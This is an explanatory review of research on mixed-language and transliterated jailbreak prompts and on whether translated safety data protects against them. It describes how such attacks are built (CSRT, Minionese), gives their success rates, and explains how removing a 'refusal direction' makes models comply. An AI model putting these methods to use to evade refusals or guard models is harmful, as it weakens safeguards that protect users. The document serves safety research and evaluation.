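# Mixed-Language Jailbreak Prompts as Safety Training Data

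## Mixed-language prompts and how translated safety data is made

A mixed-language prompt is a message to a language model that combines two or more languages or scripts. Such text is common in private chats and on social media but scarce in the data that trains models to refuse harmful requests. For languages other than English, developers mostly make that data by translating whole harmful English requests into one language at a time. An attacker can pick a form of writing that the data lacks, such as mixed-language text. In *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) built test attacks that combine up to ten languages in a single request.

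### Languages and scripts

Code-switching here means using two or more languages within one sentence or message. A switch can fall between sentences, as in "My exam is on Monday. Main apni likhavat kaise sudharun?", where the question is Hindi for "How do I improve my handwriting?" It can also fall inside a sentence, as when a Hindi clause includes English nouns and verbs. Some linguists call this second kind code-mixing. Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two terms in *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* but note that writers often use them interchangeably. Mazumder and Anil (2026) treat both kinds as one phenomenon in *A Two-Way Street*.

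When speakers switch languages within a sentence, one language (linguists call it the matrix language) usually supplies the grammar, especially the word order, and the other, the embedded language, supplies words. Speakers also tend not to switch between a root and an ending that cannot stand alone, which Gupta and colleagues list among the classic constraints on switching. For example, a Hindi speaker who wants to use the English verb "improve" adds a Hindi helper verb, as in "improve karun" (roughly "do improve"), rather than attaching a Hindi ending to "improve".

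Script is a separate matter from language. Transliteration writes the words of a language in another script and keeps the sound, not the spelling. Romanization is transliteration into Latin letters. The native script is the one in which people normally print a language, which for Hindi is Devanagari. Here is one harmless request in five forms:

| Form | The request |
|---|---|
| English | How can I improve my handwriting before the exam? |
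| Hindi in Devanagari | परीक्षा से पहले मैं अपनी लिखावट कैसे सुधारूँ? |
| Romanized Hindi | Pariksha se pehle main apni likhavat kaise sudharun? |
| Hindi-English in two scripts | Exam से पहले मैं अपनी handwriting कैसे improve करूँ? |
| Hindi-English in Latin letters only | Exam se pehle main apni handwriting kaise improve karun? |

Romanized Hindi is one language in one script, but not the script translation systems normally use for Hindi. It can therefore fall outside the training data for a different reason than the two mixed forms do. It also has no fixed spelling in everyday use, so "pehle" (before) may appear as "pahle" or "pehley".

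One measure of how densely a text mixes languages is the switch-point fraction, which is the number of places where neighbouring words differ in language, divided by the number of gaps between words. The last row of the table has nine words, eight gaps and five switches, so its fraction is 5/8, or about 0.63, which is dense. For comparison, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, had language models rewrite quiz questions as Hindi-English, and the average fraction ranged from 0.19 to 0.30, depending on the instructions.

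Mazumder and Anil's survey (October 2026) describes code-switching as frequent on social media, in messaging and in everyday talk, but gives no percentage. Measured rates depend heavily on who is writing to whom. *Disentangling Codemixing in Chats* (Churina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) collected 355,641 private messages from university students in Singapore and reports the mixed share as 22% in one part of the paper and over 30% in another. The researchers had explained code-mixing to the students and asked for relevant chats, which probably raised the share. *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026) observed 42 students using a chatbot in Aruba and Curaçao, where most people use four languages, and found more than one language in only 13 of 479 messages. The chatbot had opened every conversation in English, which may have reduced the mixing, and the students switched languages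 more readily between messages than within them.

Script habits differ by region too. According to Winata and colleagues, writers who mix English with Hindi, Bengali, Marathi or Urdu often type everything in Latin letters because it is easier, while Chinese, Japanese and Korean writers usually keep their own script. These frequencies determine how much a gap in protection matters for ordinary users, but they matter very little for an attacker, who can type whichever form works.

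### Why the same word arrives as different tokens

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed list and replaces each piece with its number on the list. The model receives these numbers instead of letters, looks up a learned vector for each, and computes with the vectors.

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The method starts from single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large sample, joins that pair into a new piece, and repeats this step until the list of pieces is full. Frequent English words end up as one piece, while words in scripts that were rare in the sample stay in fragments.

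The Hindi word से, which comes before "pehle" in the table, is romanized as "se". In UTF-8, the Devanagari spelling is six bytes long and the Latin spelling is two, and they have no bytes in common, so a tokenizer that works on bytes cannot give them a shared token. Romanization can also make a Hindi word look the same as an English one. मैं ("I") becomes "main", which gets the same token or tokens as the English word "main" in the same position, and only the surrounding words show which is meant. Spelling variants such as "pehle" and "pahle" may also be split into tokens at different points.

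The size of the effect depends on the tokenizer. In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) counted the tokens in 10,000 Hindi strings from Wikipedia, both in Devanagari and as romanized by native speakers. With GPT-4's tokenizer, the romanized text needed 0.40 times as many tokens as the Devanagari. The ratio was 1.08 with GPT-4o's tokenizer and 1.76 with Sarvam-1's, which was built for Indian languages. A tokenizer designed for Indian languages can thus need more tokens for romanized Hindi than for Devanagari. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports the same pattern for its own tokenizer, which uses 1.65 tokens per Hindi word in Devanagari and 2.73 after a rule-based romanization.

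These counts measure length and cost, not safety. A model can interpret two sequences the same way even if they share no tokens, provided its original training included enough text in both forms. But the counts do show that a safety example in Devanagari does not train the model directly on the romanized sequence, so any protection there has to come from generalization.

### From an English seed prompt to training data

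The usual recipe for translated safety data has four steps.

1. Developers collect seed prompts, harmful requests that are usually in English, from people who have tried to provoke a model into bad answers.
2. A machine translation system, or a language model doing the same job, renders each seed prompt whole into a target language, normally in that language's native script and in fairly standard spelling.
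3. The developers carry over the verdict. If the English prompt had the label "unsafe", the translation gets the same label without a fresh look. If it came with a model refusal, they translate the refusal as well.
4. They fine-tune a model on the pairs, which means continuing its training on this small, specialised set.

For a chat model, the last step typically adjusts the weights to lower the loss −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where x is the sequence of prompt tokens and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the refusal. This makes the refusal more probable after that prompt. Training a classifier works the same way, with a label in place of the refusal.

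Copying the verdict saves a great deal of annotation, but it assumes that translation preserves harm, which is not always true. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) points to evidence that translation systems can themselves introduce or obscure toxic content. The second step matters more for mixed writing. A translator asked for Hindi returns something like the second row of the table, perhaps with a name or a technical term left in English, and no step in the recipe is meant to produce text like the last three rows.

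*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early example. It introduced a test set called MultiJail and a training method called Self-Defence. For MultiJail, the researchers gathered 315 harmful English prompts, 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from a collection by the AI company Anthropic. Native speakers translated them into nine languages: Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The full set has 3,150 prompts, including the English originals. The paper classed Bengali, Swahili and Javanese as low-resource languages, meaning that current models have little training text in them. Its cut-off was 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages.

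The findings concern the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT at the time) and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gave unsafe answers to 0.63% of the English prompts and 14.92% of those in low-resource languages. For GPT-4, the figures were 0.95% and 10.16%. These rates don't describe models in use today, but later researchers, including Yoo and colleagues, have kept using the prompts as seed prompts.

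Self-Defence is a nearly pure example of translated safety data. Deng and colleagues started with 50 English pairs of prompt and answer, 30% of them about unsafe requests and the rest ordinary, and had them translated into the same nine languages. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the resulting 500 pairs cut its average unsafe rate on the non-English MultiJail prompts from 10.19% to 3.95%, a large effect for so little data. As the researchers raised the share of unsafe pairs, the model became safer but did worse on general tests of reasoning in several languages.

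The test languages were also the training languages, and each prompt in that comparison used only one of them. A further experiment came closer to mixing languages by putting a well-known English jailbreak instruction (text meant to talk a model out of its safety rules) in front of each translated prompt. GPT-3.5's unsafe rate was then 80.92% before the fine-tuning and 60.00% after it. The language change doesn't account for all of that, because the same instruction in front of English requests already produced a rate of 72.06%. When the researchers translated the instruction too, so that the whole prompt was in one language, the original model's rate fell to 58.66%, though they suspected that the model partly failed to understand the translated instruction. The experiment therefore suggests a problem with mixed prompts but can't separate the effect of mixing languages from these other effects.

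### Refusals, filters and their scores

Developers can use translated data to train two kinds of defence. Refusal training fine-tunes the chat model to decline harmful requests. A guard model is a separate classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. The operator of the chat service decides how to handle content labelled unsafe, and usually blocks it. If the guard model misses a harmful prompt, the chat model may still refuse it, but if the chat model complies, the harmful answer reaches the user unless a filter on responses blocks it. Both defences can also mistake harmless content for harmful. When a chat model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, this is called over-refusal.

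According to *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026), guard models learn mostly from text in English and a handful of other widely used languages. For low-resource languages, machine translations are often the only training text they get.

The attack success rate, one of three scores that recur in the experiments, is the share of harmful prompts that draw an unsafe answer from a chat model. The judge is now usually another language model, and the criteria for what counts as unsafe vary, so rates from different studies are not directly comparable. The attack success rate and the refusal rate also need not add up to 100%. Yoo and colleagues point out that an answer can open with an apology and then give the harmful details, so that it counts as both a refusal and a successful attack. A model that misunderstands the request may produce neither.

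The simplest score for a guard model is the unsafe-as-safe rate, the share of unsafe prompts that the model labels safe. Macro-F1 is a broader score that takes the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so a small class counts as much as a large one. The F1 score for a class is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of prompts given that label that belong to the class, and recall is the share of prompts in the class that the model labels correctly.

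Suppose a test has 100 prompts, 40 unsafe and 60 safe. A guard model flags 30 of the unsafe prompts and labels the other 10 safe. It labels 54 of the safe prompts correctly and wrongly flags the other 6.

- The unsafe-as-safe rate is 10/40, or 25%.
- For the unsafe class, precision is 30/36 and recall 30/40, which gives an F1 of about 0.79.
- For the safe class, precision is 54/64 and recall 54/60, which gives about 0.87.
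- Macro-F1 is the average of the two, about 0.83.

If 8 of the 40 unsafe prompts get unsafe answers from a chat model with no filter in front of it, the attack success rate is 8/40, or 20%.

A guard model that flags every prompt gets a perfect unsafe-as-safe rate of 0%, but it would be useless, and its macro-F1 in this example is about 0.29. The rate also leaves out some errors when there are more than two classes. Kabir and colleagues grade prompts on four levels, from safe to severe, and marking a severe prompt as merely offensive lowers macro-F1 but does not count towards the unsafe-as-safe rate.

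### Two questions

There are decent reasons to expect either that translated safety data protects against mixed-language prompts or that it doesn't. Dan and colleagues report that preference tuning, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, can carry over from one language to another. How much carries over depends on how similar the model's internal representations of the languages are. A model that has learned to refuse in English and in Hindi might therefore also refuse in a blend of the two. However, the same survey lists code-switching, transliteration and mixed scripts among the things that can weaken both classifiers and refusals. To test whether the protection carries over, an experimenter has to keep the request the same and change only its written form. Otherwise, an effect that seems to come from the written form could come from harder requests.

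If there is a gap, adding synthetic mixed-language attacks to the training data might close it. This takes little work, because a program can turn any translated prompt into a mixed one and reuse its label. It could still fail, since a model might learn patterns specific to that program or start to treat mixing itself as a sign of harm. A fair test compares two copies of one model that differ only in whether their training data included the mixed attacks, using mixed prompts from another source, including harmless ones.

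## CSRT: red-team prompts that mix up to ten languages

CSRT, short for code-switching red-teaming, is a set of 315 harmful prompts in which the language often changes from one word to the next. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Yoo and colleagues released the set in 2024 and published their paper on it at ACL 2025, a leading computational linguistics conference. Other papers, including *PolyGuard* (2025) and *CREST* (2025), have since used the set to test guard models.

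The CSRT paper's headline claim is that mixed-language prompts produce 46.7% more successful attacks than English ones. *Code Mixologist* (2026), a guide to building models for mixed-language text, cites CSRT and recommends adding mixed-language attacks to safety training. The increase in the CSRT paper's own table is much larger, but it is weak evidence for that recommendation.

### Building the prompts

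CSRT draws on MultiJail, Deng and colleagues' set of human-translated prompts. For each prompt, Yoo and colleagues gave GPT-4o all ten versions, including the English one, and asked for a single query that switches among all ten languages. They did not filter or correct the results. GPT-4o often left some languages out, so the prompts contain 7.83 languages on average. English makes up 20.9% of the tokens, and each of the other languages makes up between 7.5% and 10.4%.

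The handwriting question from the previous section might come out like this:

> How 我 posso cải thiện 글씨 kabla ya การสอบ?

The words are in English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Swahili and Thai, and translate roughly as "How I I-can improve handwriting before exam?" The language changes at six of the eight gaps between words, giving a switch-point fraction of 0.75, more than twice the average in Winata and colleagues' Hindi-English questions.

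The doubled "I" imitates a pattern in the real set. One of the samples that Yoo and colleagues print repeats the same noun in three languages. *Gradual Code-Switching as Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Representational Alignment for LLMs* (2025) cites a comparison in which redundant synonyms were the only feature that distinguished model-made mixing from human bilingual text.

Mixing languages can also drop part of the original prompt. One English seed prompt asks about a poison and says the asker wants to use it for suicide. The mixed version keeps the question but leaves out the suicide, so the two prompts differ in content as well as form. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model composing mixed prompts can make changes beyond translation. Zhou, Yao and colleagues avoid this by translating marked phrases separately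 and inserting them into the English sentence mechanically.

### Three scores from one judge

GPT-4o also graded the answers. It received the prompt, an English translation and the answer, and returned three scores between 0 and 1. The researchers converted each score to yes or no at a threshold of 0.5.

- **Attack success** means that the answer violates ethical, legal or safety guidelines.
- **Refusal** means that the answer contains a refusal phrase, whatever else it contains.
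- **Comprehension** means that the answer is relevant to the prompt. Random text and mistranslations fail, and so does a mere remark that the user is mixing languages.

A plain refusal passes the comprehension test, so a model that refuses a prompt only because it looks strange is counted as having understood it.

To check GPT-4o's grading, one of the researchers graded 120 answers by hand. The paper reports that the two sets of grades had a correlation of 90.4% for attack success, 86.1% for refusal and 92.5% for comprehension. Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, reached only 61.0% on attack success.

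The absolute rates should still be read with caution. Deng and colleagues measured an unsafe rate of 0.63% for GPT-3.5 on the same English prompts, while Yoo and colleagues found 15.43% for a later version. The change of version may explain part of the difference, but a stricter judge probably explains more. GPT-4o's English scores also suggest a stricter judge. It refused 99.18% of the prompts and gave unsafe answers to 13.65%. Because these add up to 112.83%, at least 12.83% of its answers were counted as both refusals and unsafe. Nearly all of its English answers that counted as successful attacks therefore contained a refusal phrase.

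### Results for the models of 2024

The researchers tested ten models in May and June 2024 and reported full scores for six, all of which are now outdated. Each cell below gives the percentage for English prompts, then for mixed-language prompts.

| Model | Attack success | Refusal | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15.43 → 29.52 | 98.84 → 52.73 | 94.16 → 65.40 |
| GPT-4o | 13.65 → 26.03 | 99.18 → 54.18 | 89.05 → 67.22 |
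| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.27 → 3.18 | 98.96 → 67.03 | 95.43 → 80.25 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.28 → 33.63 | 96.51 → 45.08 | 97.18 → 78.11 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 20.45 → 46.74 | 94.37 → 52.11 | 90.16 → 85.14 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.13 → 43.17 | 96.88 → 53.85 | 91.08 → 70.18 |

Attack success rose in every model, but refusals fell by much more. GPT-4o's refusal rate fell 45 points, while its attack success rate rose 12. At least 19.79% of its answers to mixed prompts were neither refusals nor harmful (100 − 54.18 − 26.03), and the drop in comprehension suggests that many of them misunderstood the prompt. Confusion can keep a model from giving a harmful answer, but it isn't a reliable safeguard.

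The comprehension scores are hard to trust. Qwen 1.5 7B, a small model, scores 18 points higher than GPT-4o on prompts that mix ten languages. But when Yoo and colleagues gave the same models harmless mixed-language questions and graded the answers for correctness, GPT-4o scored 70.90% and Qwen 47.53%.

Claude 3 Sonnet is the exception in the other direction. Its 3.18% on mixed prompts, about 10 out of 315, is well below its 13.40% in Korean alone. Claude 3 Haiku and Opus also did better on mixed prompts than on Korean ones. The researchers suspect contamination, because most MultiJail prompts come from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and were likely part of Claude 3's training. That would explain the low English rate, but it doesn't by itself explain why the mixed prompts worked less well than the Korean ones. Perhaps the English words left in the mixed prompts made them easier to recognise,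 but the paper doesn't test this.

The researchers also broke down GPT-3.5's results by type of harm. Compared with English prompts, the mixed prompts raised attack success most for the types of harm where the model had been safest. The rate rose from 0% to 7.63% for hate speech and from 1.96% to 17.06% for bias. For non-violent crime, it rose from 24.32% to 30.45%.

### Where the 46.7% comes from

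The paper describes its headline figure of 46.7% as a relative increase over English, but it never shows the calculation, and the table doesn't support it. Across the six models with printed English scores, mean attack success is 14.20% in English and 30.38% for mixed prompts, a rise of 16 percentage points, or 114%. The smallest relative rise for any of these models is 91%, for GPT-4o. The average over all ten models could be 46.7% only if mixing languages had made the other four markedly safer.

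Two other numbers match the headline figure. Dividing the English mean by the mixed mean (14.20 / 30.38) gives 46.7%, which would make the headline figure the English rate as a share of the mixed rate. Qwen's attack success rate on the mixed prompts is 46.74%. Either could be the source of a mistake. Others have repeated the figure anyway, including Zhou and colleagues as late as October 2026.

English is also a generous baseline for judging the effect of mixing. The same table has results for three other languages, each on its own:

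| Prompts | Mean attack success, six models |
|---|---|
| English | 14.2% |
| Chinese | 17.0% |
| Korean | 21.6% |
| Javanese | 26.0% |
| Mixed (CSRT) | 30.4% |

Prompts written entirely in Javanese, a low-resource language, account for nearly three quarters of the rise from English to CSRT. Mixing up to ten languages adds another 4.4 points. This increase is real for five of the six models, but it is much smaller than the comparison with English suggests.

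### What makes a mixed prompt more effective

To find out which features of the prompts matter, Yoo and colleagues varied them and tested the results on GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. They first changed the number of languages in each prompt, using two, four, six, eight or ten. Counting every possible set of languages at those sizes gives 511 mixtures per seed prompt and 160,965 in total. (The abstract gives 16,000, which is either an error or the number they tested.) Attack success rose with the number of languages and peaked at all ten, though the paper shows the values only in a chart.

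If all combinations counted equally, each language appeared equally often in mixtures of any given size, so the rise can't come from a larger proportion of rare languages in the bigger mixtures. The two-language mixtures, which come closest to how people write, were the weakest attacks. Most of these pairs are still artificial, since only 9 of the 45 possible pairs include English and the rest are pairs such as Thai and Swahili.

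The second experiment kept the number of languages at six and varied the languages used. The researchers gave English a weight of 0 and high-, mid- and low-resource languages weights of 1, 2 and 3, then added up the weights for each mixture. The sums ranged from 7 to 15, and attack success rose with the sum. The researchers take this as a sign that a model's safety in a language depends on its ability in that language.

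They also conclude that switching languages within a sentence works better than switching between sentences, based on a comparison with the Sandwich attack, an earlier method that hides the harmful question among harmless ones in other languages. Sandwich had a mean success rate of 28.0%, against 30.4% for CSRT. But Sandwich also adds harmless questions and uses different languages, so the 2.4-point difference can't isolate the effect of where the switch occurs.

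Human translations were unnecessary. In another version of the set, a language model translated each English prompt into the nine other languages and then mixed all ten. Mean attack success was 26.2%, still far above that of English prompts. Compared with the human-translated version, GPT-4o's comprehension rose from 67.22% to 87.30% and its refusals from 54.18% to 67.34%. The researchers attribute this to the machine's formal, direct vocabulary, which made harmful requests easier to detect than the slang and indirect wording of human translators. Training data generated this way will therefore probably contain attacks that are somewhat easier to detect than those built from human translations.

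### From failed refusals to missing data

*Code Mixologist* attributes the success of such attacks to harmful keywords being diluted among other words, and concludes that safety training must include mixed-language attacks. This may be good advice, but CSRT can't establish it, because Yoo and colleagues tested finished models and never varied their training data. A model could fail on these prompts because its safety data lacked mixed-language text, or because it is bad at reading a sentence in seven languages.

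Some evidence supports the second explanation. On the harmless questions, the six models' mean accuracy fell from about 75% in English to 56% in mixed form, so mixing languages impaired more than the models' ability to refuse. Extra refusal training might still help a model with poor comprehension, for example by teaching it to decline whatever looks scrambled, but that would be bad for people who mix languages innocently.

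The prompts also don't represent how people usually mix languages. No community switches between Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese in one sentence. A person who writes Hindi with English nouns uses two languages that the model has probably seen together many times. CSRT is a reasonable stress test against attackers, but its rates are weak evidence of how often refusals fail for that person.

In a later paper, *MPO*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied the training data and used CSRT as one of their tests. They took 100 harmful English prompts, each paired with a refusal and an unsafe answer, and used Google Translate to translate the pairs into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. This made 700 pairs, including the English ones. None of the added data mixed languages, and it did not include four of the ten CSRT languages (Italian, Vietnamese, Thai and Javanese).

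Their own training method, MPO, works on a quantity they call the reward gap. For a prompt x with a safe answer s and an unsafe answer u, it is

RG = (1/|s|) log p(s | x) − (1/|u|) log p(u | x),

where |s| and |u| are the lengths of the answers in tokens. A large gap means that the model strongly prefers the refusal. MPO trains the model to bring the gap in each target language close to the original model's gap in a language where it is already safe, usually English. The loss is the squared difference (β·RG_target − RG_English)², where β is a scaling constant. A second term keeps the model's internal representation of English prompts near its original state.

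The researchers compared MPO with nine existing methods on the same 700 pairs. These included ordinary supervised fine-tuning and DPO, a standard form of preference tuning. Attack success on CSRT came out as follows:

| Model | Before | Fine-tuning | DPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.10% | 13.65% | 5.71% | 1.59% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.76% | 5.74% | 5.71% | 1.90% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34.60% | 34.92% | 37.46% | 26.35% |

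For Llama 3.1, training on translated data with no mixed-language examples cut the number of successful attack prompts from 57 to 5. Eight of the nine existing training methods also lowered Llama's attack success rate. The same data lowered Qwen's rate under only two of the nine methods and Gemma's under none, although Gemma had little room to improve. Training on translated data can therefore protect against mixed-language prompts, but the effect depends heavily on the model and the training method. The experiment did not include mixed-language training data, so it can't show whether such data would have worked better.

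Zhao and colleagues count an irrelevant answer as a successful attack, so their success rates can't be compared with those of Yoo and colleagues. Some of the improvement may come from irrelevant answers turning into refusals. Their general ability tests showed little loss, but these used one language at a time, so they would not show whether the model had begun to refuse harmless mixed-language prompts.

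Even before the extra training, Llama 3.1 was safer on CSRT (18.10%) than on prompts written entirely in Korean (52.38%), Bengali (49.52%) or Swahili (37.78%). Yoo and colleagues found the opposite for Korean with its predecessor, Llama 3, where the mixed prompts were more effective than Korean ones. So mixed text isn't always harder, at least under a judge that penalises confusion.

The models in that experiment also date from 2024. Zhou and colleagues ran a more controlled test on newer models, using a different set of 190 harmful requests. They split each request into the task and its subject, and translated one or the other into Chinese or Spanish. For example, the harmless request "Write a poem about autumn rain" would become "写一首诗 about autumn rain" or "Write a poem about 秋天的雨".

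For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, changing which part of the prompt was foreign changed the refusal rate by about 5 points in three of four comparisons, but none of these differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. GPT-5.4-mini showed differences of less than 2 points, while Mistral Small 4 showed a clear difference of 13.7 points in Spanish. Both prompts in each comparison were mixed, so these figures don't measure the effect of mixing itself.

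## Minionese: translation, switching and transliteration compared

CSRT prompts change language, script and sometimes content at once, so their results can't show which change weakens a refusal. In *Minionese* (July 2026), Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra tried to separate these changes with a benchmark that rewrites the same 385 harmful requests in four ways across 18 languages. They tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on it and proposed different internal causes for different kinds of failure. The causes matter for training data because each calls for different examples. But some of the reported success rates contradict one another, and the researchers did not measure two of the proposed causes.

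### Four ways to rewrite a request

The requests come from AdvBench, a widely used English set of harmful prompts. GPT-5.4 wrote a harmless version of each by replacing the harmful phrase, and human reviewers checked that structure and length stayed the same. In one request for a letter, GPT-5.4 replaced a phrase about incitement with "encouraging peace and support toward a specific group or individual".

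The researchers sorted the languages into four tiers by how much training data exists for them:

| Tier | Languages |
|---|---|
| 1 (most data) | English, Spanish, Chinese, German, French |
| 2 | Arabic, Russian, Korean, Japanese |
| 3 | Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Swahili |
| 4 (least data) | Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní, Javanese |

Ordinary translation runs the whole prompt through Google Translate, much as developers do when they make translated safety data. A variant called translationese translates the prompt into the target language, back into English, and into the target language again, and the wording drifts a little at each step.

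In this benchmark, code-switching means translating only the stretch of words where a prompt differs from its twin and leaving the rest in English. A program finds that stretch and translates it word by word. In the harmless letter, the Japanese words for "encourage" and "peace" therefore keep their English order, which few bilingual people would use because a Japanese verb follows its object.

This design also means that the foreign words are always the ones that make the request harmful. The benchmark has no control version in which a harmless part of the sentence is foreign instead, so it can't separate the effect of mixing languages from the effect of disguising the harmful words. Zhou and colleagues varied which part of the prompt was foreign and found little difference in three of four newer models.

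For transliteration, the researchers translated the whole prompt and then changed its script. They converted Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Russian and Hindi into Latin letters, and Spanish and French into Cyrillic. They apparently did the Cyrillic versions letter by letter, since "une lettre" (a letter) becomes "уне леттре", which follows the French spelling rather than the sound. The other ten of the 18 languages, including English, already use Latin letters, so their transliterated prompts should differ little from the translated ones except in accents. The benchmark's 55,440 prompts (385 × 2 × 4 × 18) therefore likely include many near-duplicates.

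### Success rates by language and script

The three models are Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, all from 2024. Translation attacks succeeded more often in languages with fewer resources. Llama's average success rate was about 8% in tier 1 and over 70% in tiers 3 and 4. The tier 4 averages were close to 80% for Llama, 55% for Qwen and 35% for Aya, which its makers designed for multilingual use. The tiers are only a rough guide to success rates, since Hindi is in tier 3 but had a rate of 15% on Llama.

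The other transformations changed these rates a great deal, in both directions:

| Model and language | Ordinary translation | Other form |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Hindi | 15% | 99% transliterated |
| Aya, Korean | 14% | 98% transliterated |
| Qwen, Yoruba | 75% | 0% transliterated |
| Qwen, Scottish Gaelic | 90% | 0% transliterated |
| Llama, Yoruba | 100% | 82% switched |
| Llama, Zulu | 97% | 85% switched |

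Transliterated Chinese and Korean reached 97% and 99% on Llama. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that moving a language out of its native script defeats the refusal, while languages already in Latin letters are safe. The first claim fits most of their figures, but the second doesn't explain the zeros for Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic. Romanizing either language should barely change the text, so a fall from 75% or 90% to zero needs another cause. Removing accents could matter somewhat in Yoruba, where they mark tone, but a fault in producing or scoring these prompts seems at least as likely.

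Other figures add to the doubt. The paper puts transliterated Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic 38 and 44 points below Qwen's English rate, but both have a rate of 0%, so the gaps should be equal. It puts transliterated Russian 48 points below, which would require an English rate of at least 48%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, measured 9.6% for the same model on English prompts partly drawn from AdvBench. Russian also doesn't fit the script pattern, because it changes script when transliterated and yet became safer on Qwen. The same is true of French in Cyrillic, which the paper reports at 0%.

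Code-switching gave the most even results. In tier 4, the rates for Yoruba, Zulu and Guaraní were 82%, 85% and 46% on Llama, and 62%, 62% and 42% on Aya. The researchers say switching is the strongest attack in this tier, but on Llama, translating the whole prompt succeeded more often for Yoruba and Zulu. A model with limited Yoruba may get enough from the surrounding English to recognise a harmful request. This explanation is compatible with *TukaBench* (2026), which reports that English fragments in African-language prompts reduced off-target answers but did not consistently raise attack success.

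Translationese is a useful comparison because it does not mix languages. The extra round trip of translation raised the rate from 15% to 48% for Hindi on Llama and from 14% to 51% for Korean on Aya. The researchers suggest that the new wording sounds more natural, which makes harm harder to detect. Repeated translation can also make the harmful request less clear, in which case answering it may be harmless.

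The paper also describes a sharp break between tiers 2 and 3, where the share of "refusing" behaviour falls from 75% to 31% for both Llama and Aya and from 88% to 50% for Qwen. These percentages match counts out of 16, the number of language-and-transformation combinations in each of the two tiers. For Llama, 12 combinations mostly led to refusals in tier 2 and 5 did in tier 3. With so few combinations, moving one or two languages to another tier could soften the break. The paper reports that 95% of Aya's behaviour in tier 4 is compliant, which is hard to reconcile with an average translation success rate of about 35% in the same tier.

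### Success without a harmful answer

The scoring probably inflates the highest rates. WildGuard, an open guard model, judged each answer after translation into English where necessary. An attack counted as successful if WildGuard did not classify the answer as a refusal, even if it was harmless.

The benchmark's romanized Chinese has no tone marks, so many different words look the same. In the harmless request "zen yang gai shan zi ji", for example, "zi ji" can mean handwriting or oneself, depending on the tones. A model that reads it as "oneself" will offer advice on self-improvement. If a model misreads a harmful request this way, its harmless answer still counts as a successful attack.

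The researchers filtered out incoherent answers, but the filter only checked an answer's language, which characters it used and whether it was at least 20 characters long, so a fluent answer to the wrong question would pass. Nearly all answers passed. This shows only that the models wrote readable text, though Ifebi and colleagues take it as confirmation that the differences reflect real safety failures. Answers to the harmless twin prompts could have shown how well the models understood each form, but the paper reports no scores for them.

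A safe-or-unsafe score can also err in the opposite direction. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* found that about 30% of a small multilingual model's replies to mixed-language attacks were confused, and such a score would have counted them as safe.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found that a larger Qwen model complied with 24% of harmful Belarusian prompts, while the attack success rate was 16%. Kabir and colleagues scored whether each response suited the prompt's level of harm. Averaged over their models, suitable responses to Bangla prompts fell from 78.3% in native script to 77.0% in mixed form and 68.0% in romanized form. Their models and language differ from those in Minionese, but the effect of romanization they found is much smaller than a jump to 99%.

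Romanization also changes the behaviour of some stronger models. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) measured how often four closed models passed a request to a tool. Replacing Chinese characters with pinyin, the standard romanization of Chinese, raised the average rate from 43.9% to 74.4%. The rate rose by only 7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 57 for Claude Haiku 4.5. These increases don't necessarily mean more harmful answers, since a model might search because it can't make out the text.

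### The refusal direction

Inside a language model, each token has a list of several thousand numbers, called its activation, which the model updates layer by layer. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues showed, for English, that one direction in this space has a strong influence on refusal. To find it, researchers average the activations for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts and subtract one average from the other:

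r = mean h(harmful) − mean h(harmless)

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer and token. Dividing r by its length gives a direction r̂ of length 1. Removing the component along r̂ from the model's activations makes the model comply with requests it would have refused, and adding r at one layer makes it refuse more.

Wang and colleagues tested whether this direction is specific to English. They translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 other languages and computed directions from 128 prompts of each kind. Removing the English direction raised compliance with harmful prompts in every language tested. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai also raised compliance, to close to or above 90% in almost every target language.

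Yoruba was the exception. Gemma 2 9B already complied with 57% of the harmful Yoruba prompts, and adding the English direction reduced this only to 28%, while compliance fell to zero in most other languages. Directions computed from Yoruba also transferred poorly.

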